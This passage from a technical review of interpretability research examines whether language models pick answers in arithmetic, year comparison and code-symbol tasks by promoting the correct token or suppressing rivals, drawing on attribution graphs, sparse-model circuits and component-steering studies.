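| Votes from the size of the sum | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Votes from the last digit | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Probability | 16.7% | 6.1% | 74.9% | 2.3% |

Neither source gives any number negative support. The size estimate supports 94 more strongly than 95 because 94 is closer to 92, but only 95 has strong support from both sources.

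A model could make the same choice by subtraction. If the last-digit path instead subtracted 3 from every number that doesn't end in 5, the gaps between the four totals would stay the same. The answer "95" is therefore not enough to tell whether Haiku promotes numbers ending in 5 or suppresses the rest.

### Why near misses receive support

Haiku can't go straight from two numbers to their exact sum, for a reason that also explains why near misses receive support. Before its threshold, a feature's input is one contribution from each number, g(x) + h(y). It follows that

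[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

A feature that detects a sum in one step, by adding a contribution from each number and comparing the total with a threshold, must also respond to some nearby sums. For example, a feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so its input must be above the threshold for each. Those two inputs add up to the same amount as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because the same four contributions are involved. At least one of the latter inputs must therefore be above the threshold too, which makes the feature active on a pair that adds up to 4 or 6.

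Haiku avoids this with intermediate features for particular combinations, such as last digits of 6 and 9. Suppose each matching digit adds 1 to such a feature's input, and the feature activates only when its input exceeds 1.5. The digits 6 and 9 give an input of 2, which activates the feature, while 6 and 8 give only 1, which doesn't. The threshold stops a partial match from adding support for the wrong sum, so later layers don't need to reduce it.

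### Looking for inhibition of near misses

Ameisen and colleagues describe the size features in this circuit as promoting outputs in the matching range, and the feature for 6 and 9 as directly promoting numbers that end in 5. They describe no inhibitory edges to 94, 96 or other nearby wrong answers, although they report negative edges to "football" in the basketball graph.

This is only weak evidence that Haiku doesn't suppress near misses, because attribution graphs can leave out unlikely tokens such as 94 and inactive features for other sums. But a clear negative edge to 94 would be fairly good evidence of suppression, even if the graph measured edges relative to the average token. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a feature that adds 3 to the logits of 100 numbers ending in 5 raises the average logit by only 0.003, which is too little to explain an edge of −1 to 94.

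It may be better to look at the weights between features, because these exist whether or not the features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues examined these weights for addition across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only features active on at least ten sums, which removes many meaningless connections. Features for numbers ending in 5, for instance, receive input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. They also published an interactive map of 2,931 addition features in their smaller research model. They don't report how often features for sums ending in 5 have negative weights to features for sums ending in 4 or 6, but one could use the map to count this.

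To test the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal activations. Reversing the features for the final 6 suppressed the last-digit path but left the size estimate mostly intact, and Haiku confidently answered 98. The researchers warn against reading much into the exact last digit. The 8 could come from 9 + 9, but reversing the features for the final 9 instead produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Reversing the features for 6 + 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, and reversing the features for sums ending in 95 spread it more widely.

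Both promotion and suppression would produce this spread. The neighbours can become more likely relative to 95 because the logit of 95 falls or because the model stops lowering theirs. Setting the features to zero and recording the logits of 94, 95 and 96 separately would better distinguish the two explanations.

### Simple rules in neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found a similar mechanism in the neurons of Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their main results come from Llama3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Linear classifiers could reliably decode the answer only at the last position from layer 16 onwards, where the arithmetic circuit contains only MLPs. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to answer correctly.

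Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens for those numbers. Others respond to only one of the two operands and often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one rule. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model combines many small increases in the right answer's logit, and they call this a "bag of heuristics".

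In this account, the model raises the right result more than the wrong ones and doesn't need to lower the wrong ones. The rule for 150 to 180 supports 157 as well as 158, so other neurons must separate the two. But the methods were poorly suited to finding suppression. The researchers interpreted a neuron's output by looking for the number tokens it raised most, and matched it to a rule by calculating its contribution only to the right answer. Llama's gated neurons can also have negative activations, so a neuron that raises the numbers from 150 to 180 on one prompt could lower them on another.

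The test of the whole circuit can also give a high score when a wrong number narrowly beats the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average activity and divided the right answer's logit by the highest logit. They rescaled this ratio so that 0 means every component is replaced and 1 means the full model. The circuit scored 0.96 on average. For example, if the highest logit stays the same, and the right answer is 10 below it with every component replaced but only 0.4 below it with the circuit intact, the circuit scores 0.96 even though a wrong number has the highest logit.

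To find important components, Nikankin and colleagues inserted activity from an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, into the run on 226 − 68. This shows which components help the model distinguish 158 from 38. For studying neighbouring numbers, it would be more useful to insert activity from 226 − 69, which would show which components help the model distinguish 158 from 157. The researchers would also need to record the two logits separately, because their measure combines changes in the probabilities of both answers.

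### Numbers as positions on a circle

According to Ameisen and colleagues, Kantamneni and Tegmark (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025) found that models represent a number using small sets of directions that track its size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. A remainder can be represented as a position on a circle, so adding works like turning the hand of a clock. Keeping only these directions preserved much of the models' performance on addition.

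To see how such a code could choose between neighbours, suppose the true sum is s and each circle gives a candidate c the score

cos(2π(c − s)/T),

where T is the number of steps around the circle. For a true sum of 95, the scores are as follows.

| Steps around the circle | 85 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
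| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total | 3.81 | 1.12 | 4.00 | 1.12 |

The first circle separates odd numbers from even ones, so it counts strongly against 94 and 96. The scores around a circle always average zero, so some candidates must score below zero, and these negative scores alone don't show that the model is suppressing rivals. The most serious rival is 85, because three of the four circles give it the same score as 95. A separate estimate of the sum's size would help distinguish the two, as it does in Haiku.

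Real models may not use the circles this way. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe neurons as combinations of such waves followed by a threshold, which can remove the negative parts. Some of the features Ameisen and colleagues found, including one for numbers that begin with 9, don't fit the wave description. The rotation account explains how a model could represent the right sum, but not whether the model lowers the scores of particular wrong ones.

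### Sums of three numbers

In problems with three numbers, the result of part of the calculation is another kind of rival to the answer. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied problems such as "6 + 6 + 3 =" in Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, MPT-7B and OPT-6.7B. They gave the models each problem with and without a worked example, such as "1 + 3 + 4 = 8". The example raised accuracy from 28.3% to 52.1% in Pythia, on numbers up to 20, and from 30.0% to 76.7% in Llama, on numbers up to 999.

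The researchers used the logit lens to read Pythia's provisional predictions at the equals sign. In later layers, the top-ranked token was sometimes the sum of only two of the numbers, such as 4 or 7 for "1 + 3 + 4 =". The model may therefore promote a wrong number before it reaches the right one, much as Llama promotes "China" and later lowers it when naming Chinese cities. Polyakov and colleagues don't report whether the partial sums' logits fall or the full sum's logit overtakes them. Measuring this would be a good test of suppression in arithmetic.

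This question can't be answered from their main experiments, which measured only changes in the logit difference. The researchers selected problems that a model solved only with the example, then copied the activity of individual components from the run with the example into the run without it. They used the model's original wrong answer as the rival, which is a good choice because the model had actually ranked it above the correct answer.

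Some of these rivals may also be answers in the wrong format. The example seems to help mainly by showing what an answer should look like. In Pythia, copying the first MLP's output at the example's answer improved the logit difference by 3.16. Changing that answer from "8" to "15", which is incorrect, reduced the effect to 2.53, while changing it to "eight", which is correct but written as a word, reduced it to 1.53. Polyakov and colleagues also averaged the effect of many examples, with operations including addition and multiplication, into a single vector. Adding this vector raised Pythia's accuracy on problems written in digits from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a full example did. Because the vector mixes operations, it probably carries little information about particular sums.

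### Years above and below a threshold

In "The war lasted from the year 1723 to 17", any number above 23 can come next, so the model has to favour one range of numbers over another. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this task in GPT-2 Small in *How Does GPT-2 Compute Greater-Than?* (2023). *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a follow-up by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes their central result as a set of MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years. The neurons' combined contribution to the earlier years is therefore negative, not just smaller than their contribution to later years.

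Suppression is easier here than in ordinary addition because the wrong answers form a continuous range. A component can write one vector that raises late years and lowers early ones, whereas separating 95 from both 94 and 96 requires a finer distinction. But only the gap between the two groups affects their ranking, so the fact that a component lowers early years doesn't by itself show that suppression is necessary.

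Goodfire repeated the analysis with transcoder features instead of neurons. It trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 Small and built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It took the 16 features with the strongest edges to each of the top ten logits, then calculated how much each feature contributed to every possible year, for about 100 starting years. Goodfire describes four features that favour larger numbers.

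| Feature | Years it raises | Years it lowers | Dependence on the starting year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | After about 12, especially after 60 | Earlier ones | No clear pattern |
| 407684 | After about 15 | Earlier ones, strongly | Little |
| 451291 | Mainly after 39, with some exceptions | Small groups, such as those around 72 and 80 | No effect for some starting years |
| 461858 | Between 10 and about 30 | Later ones | Active only for starting years from 6 to 14 |

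Features 425104 and 407684 lower the scores of years that are wrong after 1711, but they don't compare the answer with the starting year. Feature 425104 can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. It seems to favour large numbers in general, so the comparison must depend on other features as well.

Feature 461858 is more sensitive to the starting year, but it also lowers valid answers. A war that began in 1711 could last until 1780, although few wars last that long. Some of the lowering on this task may therefore reflect how plausible an answer is rather than whether it is arithmetically possible.

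The replication confirms that features on this task lower the logits for some years, but it doesn't measure how much the model's choice depends on this suppression. Goodfire's researchers selected features by their edges to the leading logits, so they could have missed a feature that only lowered the logits for early years. They then chose the clearest examples by hand. One could measure the effect of suppression by removing only the negative contributions to early years and checking how much probability those years gain.

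### Training the components that favour a correct step

A model can also get a mathematical problem wrong without making a mistake in arithmetic. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tried to correct such errors by training a small part of the model. They used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school-level word problems, and four models from the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families. The method has three steps:

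1. The researchers collect a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem from the model. They give the model longer and longer beginnings of one solution and let it complete each with its most likely tokens. The pivotal token is the first one that changes whether the final answer is right. In one example, after "6 girls were absent, but", the word "the" led to the right answer and "no" to a wrong one.
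2. They look for components that help the model choose the better token. For each attention component and MLP neuron, they learn a switch that doubles its output when on. They train the switches to increase the logit difference between the better and worse tokens, with a penalty that keeps the number of selected components small.
3. They train only the selected components, for up to 50 steps, to increase the same logit difference.

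The table shows accuracy on 2,000 test problems. "All components" means the researchers skipped the second step and let the whole model change. LoRA is a standard method that trains a small set of additional weights.

| Model | Original | Selected components | All components | LoRA | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 0.17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% | 1.59% |
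| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 0.44% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% | 0.25% |

Scores on tests of general knowledge and truthfulness changed by at most two percentage points when the researchers trained only the selected components. The gains on word problems may be partly specific to this set of problems, because the training and test problems came from the same 100 templates.

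Only the second step of the method is certain to work by strengthening helpful components, as the method's name suggests. The switches can double a component's output but can't reduce it, so the search can't identify harmful components to weaken. But it can select components that suppress the worse token as well as ones that promote the better token, because both increase the logit difference. "Amplification" here means increasing a component's output, which may lower a token's logit.

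In the third step, training can increase, reduce or reverse a selected component's output. The training target rewards raising the better token's logit and lowering the worse token's logit equally, however improbable the worse token is, whereas in ordinary training the benefit of lowering a competing token's logit depends on that token's probability. Prakash and colleagues report the resulting accuracy but not the separate changes in the two logits, so the gains could come from strengthening helpful contributions, weakening harmful ones or both.

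Selecting components also made little difference to accuracy, since training the whole model on the same pivotal tokens gave results within 1.2 percentage points. Finding the right token mattered more. Training the selected components improved Gemma-2-2B by 11.4 points with the pivotal tokens, but by only 2.9 points with the first token at which the two solutions differed. Prakash and colleagues found that most of the models' errors came from faulty reasoning steps rather than incorrect sums, so these gains are not evidence about how a model chooses 95 over 94.

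## Code and the choice between symbols

In Python, a string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, not a double quote, although the two symbols occur in almost the same contexts. Code is full of similar choices, such as one closing bracket or two, a colon or a line break, or one variable in scope or another. These choices make clean tests because only one symbol is valid and researchers can often change which one by changing a single earlier token. Code is a promising place to look for explicit competition because there are so few serious candidates, but few researchers have measured the two symbols' logits separately.

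### Models with few connections

In an ordinary model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes the model's computations hard to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI, forcing most of the weights to zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models learned from Python code written by GPT-4 models, and the researchers tested them on 20 tasks that each involve choosing between two possible next tokens.

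For each task, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit is made of small parts called nodes, each of which can be a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They replaced all other nodes with their average activity and required the circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. At the same loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted code equally well.

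The researchers also rescaled each pruned model's logits before scoring it. A circuit can therefore leave out components that only regulate confidence, so these circuits are evidence about which symbol the model chooses, but not about confidence dampening.

### Closing a string

The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in four steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to the opening quote. They produce two signals at that position. One is positive for either kind of quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
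2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote, so the last position attends to it and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the second signal to the last position. There it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings.
4. The model reads the closing quote from this copied signal.

The circuit performs the task almost perfectly when the researchers replace everything else in the model with averages. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the work, adds that the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections. But neither test shows whether the circuit raises the right quote's score or lowers the wrong one's. Deleting the circuit removes the difference between the two kinds of string, which would hurt the model either way.

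Gao and colleagues don't report how strongly the copied signal affects each closing quote, but we can still infer something from the signal's sign. Suppose the signal is +1 in a double-quoted string and −1 in a single-quoted one. The table shows three invented sets of output weights that would each solve the task.

| Weights to the closing double and single quote | Effect in a double-quoted string | Effect in a single-quoted string |
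|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | double +2, single −2 | double −2, single +2 |
| 4 and 0 | double +4, single 0 | double −4, single 0 |
| 0 and −4 | double 0, single −4 | double 0, single +4 |

The correct quote gains 4 relative to the wrong one in every case. In the first row, the circuit raises the correct quote and lowers the wrong one in both kinds of string. In the second, it changes only the double quote, raising it in double-quoted strings and lowering it in single-quoted strings. In the third, it changes only the single quote, raising it in single-quoted strings and lowering it in double-quoted strings.

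Any weights that make the signal favour the right quote in both kinds of string must also make it lower the wrong quote in at least one of them, because changing the signal's sign reverses its effect on both quotes. This holds whether we measure the effect against a signal of zero or against the vocabulary mean. The circuit therefore probably contains rival suppression, and explicit competition if its weights resemble the first row. Gao and colleagues have published their models' weights, so others could check which row is closest.

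However, the sparse training may have encouraged this design. It limits the number of connections, and one signal with two signs needs fewer connections than two separate signals. A dense model could promote each quote through its own pathway.

### Closing a list

The second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two. Both "]" and "]]" are single tokens in this model. In simplified form, the circuit has 7 nodes and 4 connections.

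Each opening bracket produces a positive signal at its position. A head in an early layer then averages this signal by attending about equally to every token, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. For example, one opening bracket in ten tokens gives an average of 0.1, and two give 0.2.

A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no answer. It compares a depth score with the fixed score of an attention sink, which lets the head attend to nothing. Suppose the depth score is 40 times the average and the sink's score is 6. If we treat the text as a single token, the head gives the text 12% of its attention for the flat list and 88% for the nested one. The head writes a positive signal only when the list is nested, and this signal leads the model to choose "]]".

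As Gao and colleagues describe it, this circuit promotes "]]" when the list is nested and contributes almost nothing when it is flat, so the model outputs "]" by default. The signal doesn't change sign, so the argument about quotes doesn't apply. The circuit could still lower "]" on nested lists, but we can't tell because the researchers again don't give the output weights for the two tokens. They also left out 48 neurons in the last MLP after finding that rescaling the signal could compensate for removing them.

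The circuit correctly predicts two kinds of mistake. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment raises the average, and the model then ends a flat list with "]]". A long nested list lowers the average, because two opening brackets in twenty tokens give the same average as one in ten. As the list grows, support for "]]" weakens and the model wrongly chooses "]". The second mistake fits the promotion account well, because the model chooses the wrong symbol without any increase in that symbol's support.

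### Following a variable

The choice between symbols can also depend on a variable's type. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the code defines the variable "current" as either a set or a string. Later, the model has to follow "current" with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string.

The model seems to solve this with two attention heads. When the code defines the variable, the first head copies the name "current" to the position of the value, such as "set()". When the name appears again, the second head searches for a position labelled "current" and copies the type from there. This part of the circuit uses seven attention channels with 100 connections to the rest of the model. The researchers consider it harder to explain fully than the quote circuit.

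The circuit retrieves the right information before the model chooses a symbol. If retrieval works well, "+=" may never receive much support after "set()", which would leave the model little to suppress. Mohapatra and Bassett's experiments with true-or-false questions suggested a similar early selection.

Other research on variables also describes retrieval. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) looked for the components of LLaMA-13B that fetch a variable's value in arithmetic problems. At the last position, it narrowed these down to one MLP and 9 of the model's roughly 1,600 heads. In ordinary language tasks, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) found that models add a shared vector, a "binding ID", to an entity and its attributes, which keeps them apart from other entities in the same text. *How Do Transformers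 Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) concludes that a transformer can learn to use its residual stream as addressable memory, although nothing in the architecture provides for this.

These mechanisms explain how a model could find the right variable when several are in scope, but not whether it also lowers the logits of symbols that fit the other variables. Researchers could test this by putting two variables of different types in scope, changing which one the code refers to, and recording the logits of ".add" and "+=" separately.

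### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of the best models. The relevance of sparse models' circuits to larger models therefore depends on whether dense models use similar ones.

There is some evidence that dense models work the same way as sparse ones. Dense models of similar ability also make the long-list mistake, which suggests that they too estimate nesting depth by averaging. Sparse and dense models also tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but this is weaker evidence because the same is true of many pairs of models that work differently.

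Gao and colleagues also tested the connection by intervention. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing 4-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. On a double-quoted string, they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal to its value for a single quote. They then translated the change and applied it to the dense model, whose probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar intervention made the dense model more likely to end a line with a colon instead of a line break, but the effect was weaker.

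The dense model therefore uses information about quote type, and this information corresponds to the sparse model's signal. But the rise in probability doesn't show which quote's logit changed. Some similarity was also likely from the start, because the researchers trained the two models to match.

Individual weights are also much harder to interpret in dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single MLP weights to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing these places, and the researchers tested the rule on new text. They counted a weight as interpretable if restoring it only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

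By this standard, 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse model were reliably interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a dense model. For two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. In a sparse model, researchers can hope to inspect a particular connection and see whether it lowers the score of the wrong quotation mark. In a dense model, the same effect is probably spread over many weights, so they have to measure it through whole components or features.

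### When models miscount parentheses

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, studied a similar choice in seven dense models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to complete nested function calls, such as "print(str(str(" followed by a number, with the right number of closing parentheses. Each run of one to four closing parentheses is a single token, so the model chooses between four candidates. All seven models were always right when the answer was one or two, but most did badly on three and four. The GPT-2 models never got four right.

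To find out why, Rai and colleagues used direct logit attribution on attention heads and MLP neurons at the last position. They counted a component as correct on a prompt if it scored the right token at least as high as each of the other three. The table shows how many heads were correct on at least 70% of the prompts in one or more of the four tasks.

| Model | Heads | One task | Two tasks | Three tasks | All four |
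|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Rai and colleagues call components that succeed on more than one task "sound" and the less reliable ones "faulty". A head that succeeds on only one task may not be counting anything. If it always gives four parentheses the highest score, it is right exactly when the answer is four. A head that succeeds on two or more tasks must respond to the text. The single head in CodeLlama that succeeds on all four tasks was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96%. That head attends mainly to the first function whose parenthesis is still open.

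The researchers then checked which tokens each component promotes, counting a token as promoted if its score was at least half the component's highest score. Some components promoted the right token reliably, but none promoted a token only when it was right. Rai and colleagues call this "noisy promotion" and conclude that models fail when the combined support for wrong tokens outweighs the sound components' support for the right one.

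### Strengthening the sound components

They tested this explanation with a method called RASTEER, which ranks components first by the number of tasks they succeed on, then by F1, a score that combines how reliably they promote a token when it is right with how rarely they promote it when it is wrong. It then multiplies the outputs of the top components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, chosen on separate prompts. Like Constructive Circuit Amplification, it is based on the assumption that the model already contains useful components that are too weak.

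In GPT-2 XL, strengthening the top ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four parentheses. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on all four tasks, except GPT-2 Small with four parentheses. Strengthening neurons did much less, and strengthening 60 of them had no effect on GPT-2 XL's accuracy with three parentheses.

These jumps may come from small changes in the logits. Within each task, the prompts differ only in a three-digit number, so the model's scores are probably similar on all of them. Suppose the sound heads raise the logit for four parentheses by 2 relative to three, and everything else lowers it by 3. The difference is then −1, and the model gets every prompt wrong. Multiplying the sound heads' output by 1.6 raises the difference to +0.2, which is enough to correct every answer. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic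 prompts may exaggerate the benefit.

On HumanEval, a general test of writing Python functions, the effects were much smaller. Strengthening the top 20 heads changed CodeLlama's score from 30.5% to 29.9%, Pythia's from 10.4% to 11.0% and Llama2's from 11.6% to 17.1%. The intervention therefore does little harm to general coding ability, and only Llama2 clearly improved.

The models also contain redundant support for the right token. In Pythia, Rai and colleagues found two non-overlapping sets of four heads, and strengthening either set raised accuracy to about 100%. This fits the idea that many components add their support separately. But strengthening some components that matter to the task can reduce accuracy. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five heads that act at earlier positions to the strengthened set reduced accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

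### Independent votes or explicit competition

Rai and colleagues mostly describe independent contributions to the candidate tokens' scores. This is similar to the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found for facts, except that here the wrong candidates often receive more support.

However, the measurements can't rule out that the heads work by suppressing rival tokens. A head that scores the right token at −1 and the other three at −3 counts as correct, even though it lowers all four. Strengthening a head also amplifies everything it writes, including anything it subtracts from the wrong tokens. Rai and colleagues note that by assuming simple addition, they may overlook components that actively suppress noise. A better test would strengthen only what the heads add to the right token, then only what they subtract from its rivals, and compare the results.

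One neuron in CodeLlama does show explicit competition. Like the signal for quotes, it raises one candidate and lowers another, depending on the text. Its output weights place a single closing parenthesis among the ten lowest-scoring tokens, and both three and four parentheses among the fifty highest. The model's gated neurons can have positive or negative activations, and a negative activation reverses these effects. When the answer is one parenthesis, the neuron's activation averages −1.04, so it raises one parenthesis and lowers three and four. When the answer is four, the activation averages +1.29, so it does the opposite.

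The neuron is less useful for the choices that the models get wrong. It promotes three and four parentheses together, so it can help the model choose either over one parenthesis but hardly helps it choose between the two. Rai and colleagues don't report the effect of removing this neuron alone. The neuron therefore shows that explicit competition occurs between code symbols, but not that the model's choice depends on it.

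### Attribution graphs of code

Attribution graphs could show inhibition between two symbols as negative edges. *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of such graphs for code so far, built a graph for each line that Gemma-2-2B-it wrote in Python, Java and C++. It summarised each graph with measures such as its number of active features, its density and how strongly it depends on a few central nodes, then trained a classifier to predict from these measures whether the line was correct, as judged by GPT-4o.

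Given one faulty and one correct Python line, the classifier rated the faulty one as more suspicious 79.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figures were 68.1% for Java and 72.2% for C++. Methods that don't use the graphs reached at most 59.1% in any language. But when the classifier was trained on one language and tested on another, it was right only 53% to 62% of the time, so most of what it learned seems specific to one language. These results also provide little evidence about suppression, because the measures describe the shape of a graph rather than the signs of its edges.

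One case study comes closer to a choice between symbols. In a binary search, the model wrote "high = mid" instead of the correct "high = mid - 1". He and colleagues traced the error to a feature in the middle layers, which they interpret as a tendency to match greedily. When they set this feature to zero, the model wrote the correct line. They also report correcting errors by strengthening features that had been too weak.

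After "mid", the model must choose between ending the line and continuing with a minus sign. The feature could have caused the error by promoting the line break or by lowering the minus sign's logit, but He and colleagues don't report the two logits or a negative edge to either token. Promoting the line break would make the feature a faulty promoter of the kind Rai and colleagues describe, while lowering the minus sign's logit would be suppression of the right answer. In either case, the researchers suppressed the feature themselves, so the correction isn't evidence that the model normally suppresses wrong symbols.

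No published attribution graph of code appears to show an inhibitory edge between candidate symbols that has been confirmed by intervention. Researchers have hardly looked for such edges, and the usual pruning of the graphs could remove them.

No study appears to have compared suppression in code and in prose with the same method. The count of feedforward loops in Neuronpedia's graphs included code among other tasks but ignored the signs of edges, and Patrawala and colleagues' results for brackets and line breaks concern corrections between layers, not competing tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim applied one test to a sparse model of code and a sparse model of stories, but the two models differ in more than their training text, and the test measures how easy a weight is to describe. So the idea that code requires more direct competition than prose remains untested.
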